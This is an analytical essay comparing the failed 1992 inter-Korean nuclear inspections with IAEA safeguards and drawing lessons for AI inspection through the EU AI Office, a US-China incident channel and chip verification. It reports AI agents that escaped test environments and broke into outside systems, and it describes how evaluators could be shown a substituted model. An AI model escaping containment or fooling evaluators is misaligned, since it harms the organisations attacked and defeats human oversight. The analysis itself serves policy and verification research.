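On 31 December 1991, eighteen days after Argentina and Brazil signed the Quadripartite Agreement, negotiators from North and South Korea agreed on the Joint Declaration on the Denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula, which also promised mutual inspections. A joint commission met thirteen times to arrange the inspections, but none ever took place. IAEA inspectors were working in North Korea during the same months, so we can compare what each scheme achieved against the same suspected programme.

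### The declaration and its site-selection rule

The United States had kept nuclear weapons in South Korea for decades. In September 1991 it decided to give up its short-range ones, and in December President Roh Tae-woo announced that none remained in the South. North Korea had been demanding a much wider ban, which would have covered visits by American nuclear-capable ships and the American promise to defend the South with nuclear weapons. On 26 December it dropped these demands and accepted most of the South's draft. *Regional Non-Nuclear Options from South Korea's Perspective* (Cheon, 2015), written in the mid-1990s at a South Korean research institute, suggests that the North wanted better relations with the United States and Japan, which had insisted that it settle the nuclear question first.

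The declaration took effect on 19 February 1992. Both sides promised not to make, hold or use nuclear weapons, and not to possess plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel. The second promise goes beyond the NPT, which allows such plants if they are under safeguards.

Article 4 allows inspections of places "chosen by the other side and agreed upon between the two sides", according to the English text from the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The side that wanted to inspect could name a site, but the side that owned it could refuse. The declaration left everything else to the new Joint Nuclear Control Commission, including how often inspectors would come and how much notice they would give. The two Koreas thus promised inspections before negotiating the rules, whereas Argentina and Brazil had written the basic rules of their system into a treaty before inspections began.

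### Thirteen meetings

The talks were in trouble before the commission first met on 19 March 1992. In February North Korea rejected trial inspections and asked for the commission to act against nuclear threats from outside the peninsula. The Los Angeles Times' *North Adds New Demand in Koreans' Nuclear Talks* (1992) interpreted this as a reference to Japan. The two sides then gave themselves about two months to agree on rules, with inspections to follow within 20 days. The Christian Science Monitor's *Two Koreas Launch Joint Nuclear Committee* (1992) noted that the agreement seemed to set no strict schedule and named no site in the North.

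The two sides' proposals were far apart from the start.

| Question | South Korea | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| What would the South inspect? | Nuclear plants and military bases | The Yongbyon nuclear complex only |
| What would the North inspect? | An equal number of nuclear plants and military bases | All US military bases in the South |
| How many visits a year? | 56 by each side: 16 regular and 40 special | No yearly quota; both inspections to happen at the same time |
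| Who would choose the sites? | Both sides for regular visits, the inspecting side alone for special ones | Both sides, as Article 4 says |
| Could the host refuse a special visit? | No, and it would get only 24 hours' notice | It rejected such visits altogether |

The figures of 16 and 40 visits come from NTI's *Joint Declaration of South and North Korea on the Denuclearization*, a chronology of the talks, and add up to the 56 that Cheon reports. NTI says all 40 special visits would have been to military bases, but Cheon puts the number of base visits at 20.

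The special visits were what arms negotiators call challenge inspections, which the inspecting side can demand at any place it chooses. South Korea wanted them because it feared that the North had hidden plants and would refuse visits to them if it could. North Korea replied that the special visits violated Article 4, and it was right on the text. But the allies seem to have read the declaration differently. Morse, a writer for the US government's information agency, reported in April 1992 that the declaration included a right to carry out challenge inspections of suspect nuclear plants and military bases.

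The dispute over bases was just as hard to settle. North Korea said it could not accept Roh's word that the American weapons had gone, because Roh had never controlled them. South Korea answered that the IAEA had been inspecting the South's nuclear plants since 1975, so a fair exchange would match access to plants with access to plants, and access to bases with access to bases. In June it said the North could inspect US bases if the North opened its own military bases in return. The North refused, and also argued that IAEA inspections had by then removed all suspicion about its nuclear programme, a claim that soon looked much weaker.

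In January 1992 South Korea cancelled that year's Team Spirit, a large annual exercise with American forces. In the autumn it decided to hold the exercise again in 1993 because the talks were making no progress. NTI records that North Korea withdrew from the talks in October but attended a meeting on 27 November. The South then offered to cancel the exercise if at least one inspection took place before the prime ministers met on 21 December, but none did. At the thirteenth meeting, on 25 January 1993, North Korea refused to negotiate on anything until the allies cancelled Team Spirit, and the commission did not meet again. Graham (2019) notes in *Reducing Nuclear Dangers on the Korean Peninsula* that the declaration has no termination clause and is arguably still in force.

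### What the plutonium samples showed

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect only on 10 April 1992. On 4 May, North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration. It said that it had separated plutonium at Yongbyon only once, in 1990, obtaining about 100 grams from a few damaged fuel rods. That is too little for even a crude bomb. It called the plant where it did this the Radiochemical Laboratory. Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, visited in May and said that the plant, once finished, would count as a reprocessing plant, which the Joint Declaration banned.

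Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste. They also wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where technicians handle newly purified plutonium. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) describes three ways the results contradicted the declaration.

The plutonium's age was the most telling evidence. A small part of plutonium is plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. After t years, the ratio is roughly 2^(t/14.3) − 1, or 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. If the North had separated plutonium only in the spring of 1990, swipe samples taken in mid-1992 should all have shown about 10%. The IAEA's analyses instead pointed to separation in each of 1989, 1990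 and 1991.

The mix of plutonium isotopes in North Korea's waste did not match the mix in its separated plutonium either. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of its plutonium that is plutonium-240. Reprocessing can't change that share, because it is a chemical process and all plutonium isotopes behave alike chemically. Plutonium recovered from a batch of fuel should therefore have the same mix of isotopes as the traces left in the waste. In a briefing published by the IAEA (1993), Blix told the UN Security Council that the waste and the plutonium were like two gloves that don't match, so there should be more plutonium that matched the waste and more waste that matched the plutonium.

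The isotopes also indicated that the fuel had spent longer in the reactor than North Korea claimed, so the rods would have held more plutonium.

North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had not properly allowed for differences between fuel rods. According to Albright, some American and IAEA officials thought that this might explain a few of the discrepancies. It could not explain the results from the glove boxes.

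None of this showed how much plutonium was missing, because a sample can prove that another batch existed without revealing its size. The extra plutonium amounted to a few tens of grams at most if it came from a small research reactor, but it could be several kilograms if it came from the larger reactor at Yongbyon. Drawing on intelligence as well as the inspections, Albright wrote that the North might have separated 6 to 13 kg, enough for one or perhaps two bombs, but warned that such estimates could be too high.

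The waste could have settled the question. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix said that producing each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. At that rate, 6 to 13 kg would have left 1,200 to 2,600 cubic metres, which is very hard to hide.

### The IAEA asks to see the waste

In the autumn of 1992 member states gave the IAEA satellite pictures of two places at Yongbyon that looked like waste stores. One was an outdoor site, since covered with earth and planted with trees and shrubs. The other was a building near the Radiochemical Laboratory. Early pictures showed two storeys, but later ones showed earth heaped around the lower storey. IAEA officials had gone inside on 14 September, before they saw the pictures, and found what looked like a single storey containing military equipment.

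North Korea had earlier invited IAEA officials to visit any site they liked, but it now refused to let them see these two, saying that the sites were military and that the IAEA was using another country's intelligence. Blix replied that a military label could not exempt a site if there was good reason to think it held nuclear waste, and he offered to discuss ways of protecting genuine secrets. On 9 February 1993 he formally asked for a special inspection, the first the IAEA had requested at an undeclared site.

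The IAEA needed North Korea's agreement to enter the two sites, much as South Korea would have under the mutual inspection scheme, but the IAEA's Board could demand urgent action if North Korea refused. The safeguards agreement, quoted in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), gave the Board the same power to do this as the Euratom agreement did. The Board used it on 25 February, without a vote. North Korea announced on 12 March that it was leaving the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council.

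The inspectors still did not get in. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT in June, but in spring 1994 it unloaded the larger reactor so quickly that inspectors could not select the fuel rods that would have revealed the reactor's history. The United States began to seek UN sanctions, which China and Japan opposed. In October 1994 Washington settled for the Agreed Framework, under which the North would freeze its programme in return for two new reactors. *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Moon, 2003) lists the two waste sites, the swipe samples and the fuel rods among the matters that inspectors still had to settle. By then the North had expelled the IAEA and said it had nuclear weapons.

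The IAEA could discover that a declaration was false and say so with authority, but it could not force a determined government to let inspectors into a site. It also needed other countries' satellite images to know which sites to ask about. It still achieved far more than the joint commission did. If the IAEA had delayed its inspections until the two Koreas agreed on theirs, it would have had no samples to analyse.

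### Bad faith, a bad rule or an unfinished war

Most people who have studied the case probably think that North Korea never meant to allow real inspections, and a good deal of evidence supports this view. North Korea was building a banned reprocessing plant when it accepted the ban, and according to a US official whom Albright cites, it disguised the waste sites shortly before the IAEA arrived. After the commission's first meeting, it described its agreements with the South as non-binding statements of intent. US records released by the National Security Archive (2017) show that American officials expected it to negotiate in bad faith or look for loopholes, although this does not show what North Korea intended.

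Some of the North's behaviour fits this explanation less well. It let the IAEA take the samples that exposed it, and its technicians had to improvise to reach the most radioactive waste. Perhaps it underestimated what a laboratory could learn from a swipe sample. It had also been asking to inspect American bases since 1991, before there was a commission to obstruct. But if it wanted the talks to fail, demanding access to every US base was a safe way to make that happen, because the Americans were certain to refuse.

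Under the site-selection rule in Article 4, either Korea could block a visit without breaking a promise, and neither could take the dispute to a higher body, as the IAEA's inspectors could take theirs to the Board. A stronger rule would probably not have produced inspections, since North Korea also refused the IAEA, whose agreement had one. But it would have made the refusal a clear breach. In April 1993 the Board could announce that North Korea had broken its obligations, whereas South Korea could say only that the talks had failed.

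The third explanation is that two countries still technically at war were trying to inspect each other's defences. As early as December 1991, South Korea refused to cancel its military exercises until the North agreed to a date, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Koreas Plan More Talks on Nuclear Issue*. The North later gave Team Spirit, the allies' military exercise, as its reason for ending the talks. But the exercise can't explain why the talks failed in the spring and summer of 1992, because the allies had cancelled it that year and the commission still agreed on nothing. The dispute over bases is a more convincing cause. Each government wanted to inspect what it feared most, a plutonium plant for the South and the American military for the North, so an equal number of visits could not have made the inspections equivalent.

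The three explanations are compatible, and the evidence does not show clearly how much each one mattered. North Korea's undeclared plutonium suggests that bad faith alone would have stopped any inspection that might have found it. Cheon recalls in *Applying ABACC Experiences to the Korean Peninsula* that the negotiators had made some progress on nuclear plants before the argument over bases, so an honest North Korea might have reached a deal limited to those plants.

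### Does trust have to come first?

Cheon came to think that the two Koreas were wrong to agree to mutual inspections before taking smaller steps to build confidence. Argentina and Brazil created ABACC after years of improving relations and a return to civilian government. His earlier paper makes the same point about the superpowers, which accepted inspectors on each other's soil only after years of hotlines, notifications and data exchanges. In the meantime, they could also watch each other by satellite. The Koreas had few ways to monitor each other from a distance, so they would have depended entirely on inspectors on the ground, the most intrusive method.

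He also thought mutual inspection could be worth the trouble, because Korean inspectors would share a language and might notice things foreigners missed. He proposed a Korean version of ABACC that would work alongside the IAEA and have its own right to make special inspections. To get past the old dispute, South Korea and the IAEA could visit the two suspected waste sites while North Korea visited two American bases.

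When he presented this plan at a workshop, one participant objected that no sequence of steps would help if North Korea did not want inspections, and asked whether any couple had ever failed to marry because they did not know the wedding procedure. Another speaker, giving the Brazilian view, agreed that the political decision had to come first. The objection is strong, but it applies more to inspection by an adversary than to inspection in general. North Korea trusted neither South Korea nor the IAEA, and accused the IAEA of joining a plot against it. It still admitted six IAEA inspection teams between May 1992 and early 1993, because it had signed an agreement that already settled which plants they could enter and what they could do there.

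## Who could act as a regional or bilateral AI inspectorate today

No global AI body yet requires its members to accept inspection. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and holds a regular dialogue among governments, but neither involves inspections. Some possible regional partners for such a body already exist. The European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce rules on developers of large AI models since August 2026. In September the United States and China agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. A network of government institutes has jointly tested models since 2024.

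The nuclear cases suggest asking how independent each candidate's inspectors are of the people they inspect, what they can make those people show them, and whether they have the skill and equipment to judge what they are shown.

### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and power chatbots and agents. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report, every provider must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on its model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the model and its hardware from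 attack, and report serious incidents.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, summarises the new powers as evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining their providers. The Act sets them out in steps:

- Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and any further information it needs to check compliance.
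- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through the interface that software developers use, or by other technical means, including the source code. It can also appoint outside experts to do the work.
- Under Article 93, it can require a provider to comply with the rules or reduce a risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
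- Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion. Refusing access for an evaluation is itself an offence.

Article 92 matters most for an inspectorate because it lets the AI Office make its own measurements, as the IAEA does, and not just read the developer's results. How much the Office learns depends on how many test runs it can do, and Article 92 sets no minimum. If a model attacks outside computers in 1% of test runs, an evaluator has a 63% chance of seeing at least one attack in 100 runs and a 95% chance in 300.

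An evaluator who tests through an interface sees only the model's replies and has to trust that they come from the model customers use. A developer could connect a more cautious version for the test, much as a plant manager could put dummy containers on the shelf. Checking the source code would not be enough to detect the substitution, because a model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the numbers that training produces. The Act does not mention weights, though its wording is probably broad enough to cover access to them.

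### Requests for information so far

The Commission used its power to ask questions within a month, after AI agents had escaped from tests over the summer. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) describes two cases. In July an agent running on two OpenAI models left its closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests.

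The AI Office sent its requests in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

The Commission sent two sets of requests, according to Mondaq. One asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and went to companies including developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. News reports tend to merge the two. Arab48, for example, describes replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. If Mondaq is right, the number of developers that had to answer the safety questions is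 unknown and may be much smaller than 30. The Commission did not at first name any recipients, but a later cash.ch headline, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, names two.

It is unclear how binding the requests were, since Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". For one class of AI systems, according to Mondaq, companies don't have to answer a simple request, although the Commission can fine a company that gives a misleading answer. But Article 91, which covers models, requires the provider to supply what the Commission asks for, so the recipients probably had to reply.

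On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). As of 11 October it was still reviewing the replies. As far as is publicly known, it has not yet evaluated a model under Article 92, restricted one or fined a provider under these rules.

One reason may be that it is still building the means to do so. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German report, describes plans for secure test environments in which the Commission can examine the most advanced models itself. The Commission also has a scientific panel of 60 expert advisers. Until the test environments are ready, the AI Office will depend more on outside experts and on developers' own tests. An inspectorate can work with borrowed laboratories, as ABACC does, but ABACC borrows them from governments rather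 than from the companies it inspects.

### A regulator of a market, not a territory

Euratom inspects plants in its member states, regardless of who owns them or buys their product. The AI Office's powers instead depend on whether a company offers its model in the EU, and most leading developers have their headquarters, engineers and largest computers elsewhere.

| Model | Can the AI Office act? |
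|---|---|
| An American company sells access to it in the EU | Yes, and the company must appoint a representative in the EU |
| An American company uses it only inside its own laboratories | Probably not |
| A Chinese company publishes the weights for anyone to download | Yes, but it cannot retrieve copies that people already have |
| A French company trains it and sells it in the EU | Yes, and the company's offices and staff are within reach of EU courts |
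| A European army uses it only for defence | No |

The gap in the second row is the most serious, though its exact extent is open to argument. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, and Stan writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release. A company that plans to sell a model in the EU has some duties before then, such as notifying the Commission when training passes the 10²⁵ threshold. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and a company that keeps a model for its own use has hardly any duties under the Act.

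This matters because the summer's attacks happened during tests. The AI Office's power to demand access to the models involved would have depended partly on whether the same models were on sale in Europe. Cornelißen notes that the Commission declined to comment on which versions were available in the EU.

Articles 91 to 93 also give the AI Office no right to enter a developer's offices or data centres, whereas Euratom's inspectors can enter any plant. The Office can ask for documents and test a model remotely, but it would struggle to discover a model that nobody had told it about.

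For the same reason, the Commission's strongest sanction, forcing a model off the European market, would make the developer harder to monitor. It would protect Europeans from the product, but the developer could go on training and selling the model elsewhere. The Commission would then have less legal basis for asking about that model or its successors, unless the company wanted to return. The threat could still work well, because the developer would lose a large market.

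The AI Office is fairly independent of the companies it is most likely to investigate. Most are American or Chinese, so EU governments have little reason to shield them. Outsiders worried that Euratom would be too lenient with its members, but Washington and Beijing are more likely to suspect the AI Office of being too harsh, or of using safety rules to help European companies. In July the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which will not have eased that suspicion in Washington. A better test of the AI Office's independence would be how it treats Mistral, the French developer, if it finds a problem there.

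The AI Office would also have difficulty sharing what it finds. Unlike Euratom, it has no duty to report to an international inspectorate. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators only if the two sides have a suitable confidentiality agreement. The EU would probably need a new agreement, and perhaps new law, before outsiders could check the AI Office's conclusions against its evidence.

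### Washington and Beijing agree to talk

The American and Chinese arrangement covers the two countries with the most advanced AI industries, but it has almost none of the AI Office's powers. It came out of trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September 2026. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that the chief trade negotiators, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, set up an AI dialogue and held its first session during those talks.

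The US and Chinese governments announced the result on 25 and 26 September, around President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical. Each describes a dialogue to exchange views on "risks and benefits", with another session in or by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American statement uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese one uses "AI". The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

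According to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, Bessent said the talks could include responses to agents that nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. In a speech on 10 November, quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

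Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The article mentions neither the incident channel nor any form of inspection. A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on a rule for military AI, but his remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) leave the exact rule unclear. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, but also that no "major military operation" should start without a human, which would leave many smaller decisions to machines.

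No written statement from the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be difficult even with inspectors. A log can show that an officer pressed a button before a missile launch, but not whether he had time to think about it, and a software update could later remove the need for his approval.

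The incident channel is vague too. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place separately from the summit. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

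### How far a warning is from an inspection

A communication channel carries only what the sender chooses to share. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who considers a hotline a step in the right direction. But if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, he writes, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

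Suppose an AI agent running on an American model breaks into the control system of a Chinese power company. Washington tells Beijing it was an accident. Beijing has to decide whether to believe this, knowing that an American intelligence service would want Washington to say the same thing after a deliberate attack. The Americans could share the agent's instructions and a log of its actions, but they could have edited both, just as a nuclear plant operator can falsify its records of nuclear material. For independent evidence, either Chinese engineers would have to examine the machines, or the two countries would need a recording device that both had trusted before the incident.

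Even an unverified warning can be useful, because the power company could disconnect its systems within minutes, before anyone had established the cause. If warnings proved accurate over several incidents, each side would have some reason to believe the next one. For this to work, the two sides would have to agree on what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asks whether the definition would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. A narrow definition would let either side stay silent about an embarrassing accident without breaking the agreement.

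The arrangement has no inspectors, right of access or technical staff. Any independence would have to come from rivalry between the two governments, as with Argentina and Brazil. It would also have the same weakness, because the two governments share an interest in keeping other countries out of their laboratories.

The United States and China also disagree about global governance of AI. Yeni Şafak reports that China's foreign ministry wants the UN to have a central role, while VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". A bilateral arrangement might therefore grow without any global body to check it, whereas Argentina and Brazil could turn to the IAEA from the start.

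Hotlines have sometimes come long before inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union set up theirs in 1963, and their inspectors began visiting each other's missile sites in 1988. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research centre, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### Proposals for mutual verification

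Researchers outside government have worked out what the two countries would have to show each other under a stricter agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips, such as a ban on deploying a powerful model widely until someone has evaluated its risks. It proposes six largely independent ways to check compliance, which combine security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and human sources such as whistleblowers. The aim is for each side to learn whether the other follows the rules without learning how its models work.

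*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, ban some kinds of research and track AI chips.

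| Arrangement | What one side would see of the other | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Whatever the other side reports | Agreed in September 2026 |
| Exchange of testing practices | How the other side tests its models, not the models themselves | Expected by Bessent in November 2026 |
| Baker and colleagues | Whether large groups of chips are following an agreed rule | Research proposal |
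| Scher and colleagues | Where chips are, what they are doing and how large training runs are, with checks for banned research | Draft treaty with no government behind it |

The third and fourth rows would amount to inspection. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that much of the technology they need has not yet been built or thoroughly tested. Scher and colleagues concede that governments currently lack the political will for their treaty.

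Chip tracking also raises political problems. The United States restricts which chips China may buy, and AsiaOne reports that the Commerce Department tightened the limits again in November, including on chips that Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres. If China declared all its chips to American inspectors, Washington would learn how well those restrictions work and which chips had got around them. Beijing would have good reason to refuse, or to insist that Washington relax the restrictions first. American companies would fear that Chinese inspectors had come to steal their models. Bessent regards America's technological lead as its best defence against dangerous Chinese models, so his government would probably take that fear seriously.

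The IAEA could work around Brazil's similar worry at Resende because both sides can weigh uranium, but with AI the two governments would first have to agree on what to measure.

### The network of government institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science works mainly on that kind of agreement on measurement. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU takes part through the AI Office. China was not a founding member, so the network did not begin as a forum for the United States and China.

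The network has run at least three joint testing exercises. In the first, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B, on general knowledge, several languages and its tendency to make up facts. According to a US Commerce Department fact sheet from that November, seemingly minor differences in how each institute tested and hosted the model could change the results. The second exercise tested two models in ten languages. The third, in 2025, dealt with agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The institutes concentrated on how to run such tests rather than on which model was safest.

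When Euratom and the IAEA analyse halves of the same uranium sample, they know roughly how much their results should differ by chance. If two institutes get different scores for an AI model, they may not know whether the developer gave them different versions, one of them made a mistake, or a small difference in method, such as the wording of the instructions, changed the score. Until they can tell these causes apart, a global body would find it hard to audit one institute's result by repeating the test.

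Anyone can download and test a model whose weights are published, but testing an unreleased model usually requires permission. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. These agreements are voluntary, and the British institute also has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model. Institutes can learn a lot from voluntary access, perhaps more than the AI Office can from formal requests, because engineers tend to be more open with people who are helping them find faults. But a developer can offer less time, a restricted version or no access, and an institute that wants to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism.

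The institutes have a basic kind of independence because they don't belong to the companies they test. But they are part of governments, several of which are trying to attract AI investment, and the American institute is in the Commerce Department. For an outsider, a favourable report from that institute on an American model would be roughly like a report the IAEA receives from a national nuclear accounting office, useful but still in need of checking.

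Some of the network's institutes have years of experience in testing advanced models, but they need permission to do it. The AI Office can demand access to models but is not known to have evaluated one. As a member of the network, it can learn testing methods from the others, but it cannot lend them its legal powers, which only the Commission can use. The American institute would have to check its agreements before passing on anything OpenAI or Anthropic had shown it in confidence.

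## What an entry rule for regional AI inspection would have to say

Suppose governments set up a global AI body whose members must declare every data centre above an agreed number of AI chips and every training run above an agreed size. One applicant already belongs to a regional inspectorate that visits its data centres, so it asks the global body to send fewer inspectors. An entry rule would settle how many fewer, on what conditions and for how long.

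The nuclear agreements contain most of what an entry rule for regional AI inspection would need. The draft rule below adapts seven of their clauses. Its wording and 14-day deadline are illustrative.

| Subject | Nuclear precedent | Draft AI clause |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Argentines inspect in Brazil and Brazilians in Argentina | Inspectors come from a different member state, have no financial tie to the developer and need no government's approval for their findings |
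| Comparable methods | Credit depends on "technical effectiveness" (1991) | The regional body counts chips, measures training runs and tests models by the global body's published methods |
| Reports | ABACC reports every inspection to the IAEA | The global body receives every inspection report and the data behind it within 14 days |
| Own measurements | Both agreements require them | The global body chooses sites itself, measures again there and reaches its own finding |
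| Reduced effort | Euratom's five conditions | The global body makes fewer visits to a site only while the regional body completes its own visits, reports on time and leaves no discrepancy unexplained |
| Equal treatment | Japan's and ABACC's assurances | Any inspectorate that passes the same published tests gets the same reduction |
| Leaving | The letters that tied IAEA safeguards to the NPT | A state that leaves the regional body stays under global inspection, at full effort from that day |

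### Fitting the clauses to AI

Independent inspectors are hard to find because many of the people who understand advanced models have worked for the companies that build them. Nuclear inspectors do not have to be as capable as the people they inspect, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that anyone verifying an AI system's capabilities does. The rule could therefore set two standards. Counting chips takes no experience of training models, so the rule could bar anyone who has ever worked for a developer from that job. It could bar people who test models only from inspecting companies where they have worked or hold shares.

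Comparable methods matter because two inspectorates can't check each other's results if they count different things. One might count the operations in an abandoned training run while the other leaves them out. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes regional authorities, under bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN or Mercosur, that would certify compliance and adapt standards to local rules. These authorities could add their own requirements, but they should not change the counting methods, because that would defeat the purpose of this clause.

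The global body should publish these methods, since the IAEA has never said what makes a regional system effective enough to earn credit. It should put them in a technical annex that its board can amend by vote. Baker (2023) found in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the IAEA could adopt new inspection technology by majority vote, whereas wider inspection rights needed ratification by national legislatures, took years longer and still apply in fewer countries.

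The draft requires more reporting than either nuclear protocol because it covers the raw data from inspections that the global body did not attend. In AI, that data could include code and training logs that a company would refuse to send abroad. The regional body could leave the files under seal at the company and send the global body only a digital fingerprint of each one, a short string of characters calculated from the file. The fingerprint would no longer match if anyone altered the file later, but it would not show that the file was accurate when the inspectors received it.

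The reduction in visits should end automatically when the regional body breaks a condition. Under the 1973 agreement, a committee meets to discuss such problems, but a developer could finish a large training run before a committee reached agreement. The reduction should also end at any site that replaces its chips or rebuilds its network, because the earlier measurements would no longer describe the site.

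Equal treatment conflicts with the draft's standard of independence. A national office can't pass a test that requires inspectors from another country, and a large AI power without regional partners would object, as Japan did in the 1970s. The drafters could offer national offices a smaller reduction in visits or accept that such a country might stay out. Equal treatment would also spread mistakes. If the global body halved its visits in Europe and later found that the regional checks were weak, other inspectorates would already have claimed the same terms. The global body therefore needs the right to raise the tests for everyone at once.

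The exit clause works only if each state's duties rest on its own agreement with the global body rather than on the regional treaty. The global body would also need copies of the regional accounts, or it would have to count every site afresh. With AI, a regional regulator may lose its authority even when no state has left. For example, a developer could escape the EU's AI Office by withdrawing from the European market. The clause should restore full global inspection in that case too, at any site in a member state.

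### What the global body could measure for itself

Chips are the easiest thing to check, because inspectors can count them. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 IAEA tools with possible AI versions. One of the AI versions is a confidential hardware inventory for each data centre, modelled on the itemised list of nuclear material that a plant submits. Krawec rates its current feasibility as low because no central body can demand it, but an entry rule would require such a body anyway.

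Inspectors could draw up a balance for chips as they do for nuclear material, but with less uncertainty, because chips can be counted individually. If 200 are missing, someone has made a clerical mistake or moved them.

Checking every chip in a large data centre would be slow and would expose much of its design. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors visit only the largest clusters and examine randomly chosen chips or racks to check for tampering with remote monitoring equipment. If an operator has altered 20 of 1,000 racks, inspectors who examine 50 at random have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of them.

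Between visits, both sides could watch the gates where chips enter and leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this as highly feasible within two years, since data centres already have fences and cameras. According to the paper, inspectors would probably install their own cameras inside and point them at the chips.

The global body could also compare declared inventories with what factories have shipped. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. A regional inspectorate could make the same comparison for its own members, but it could not tell whether a missing shipment had gone to another region, as the global body could if all the regions reported to it.

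Inspectors can check a data centre's floor area, cooling equipment and electricity supply. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller sites may look like ordinary buildings. Power use is a rough guide to computing capacity, but a site that mixes old and new chips is harder to judge because the older ones use more electricity for the same work.

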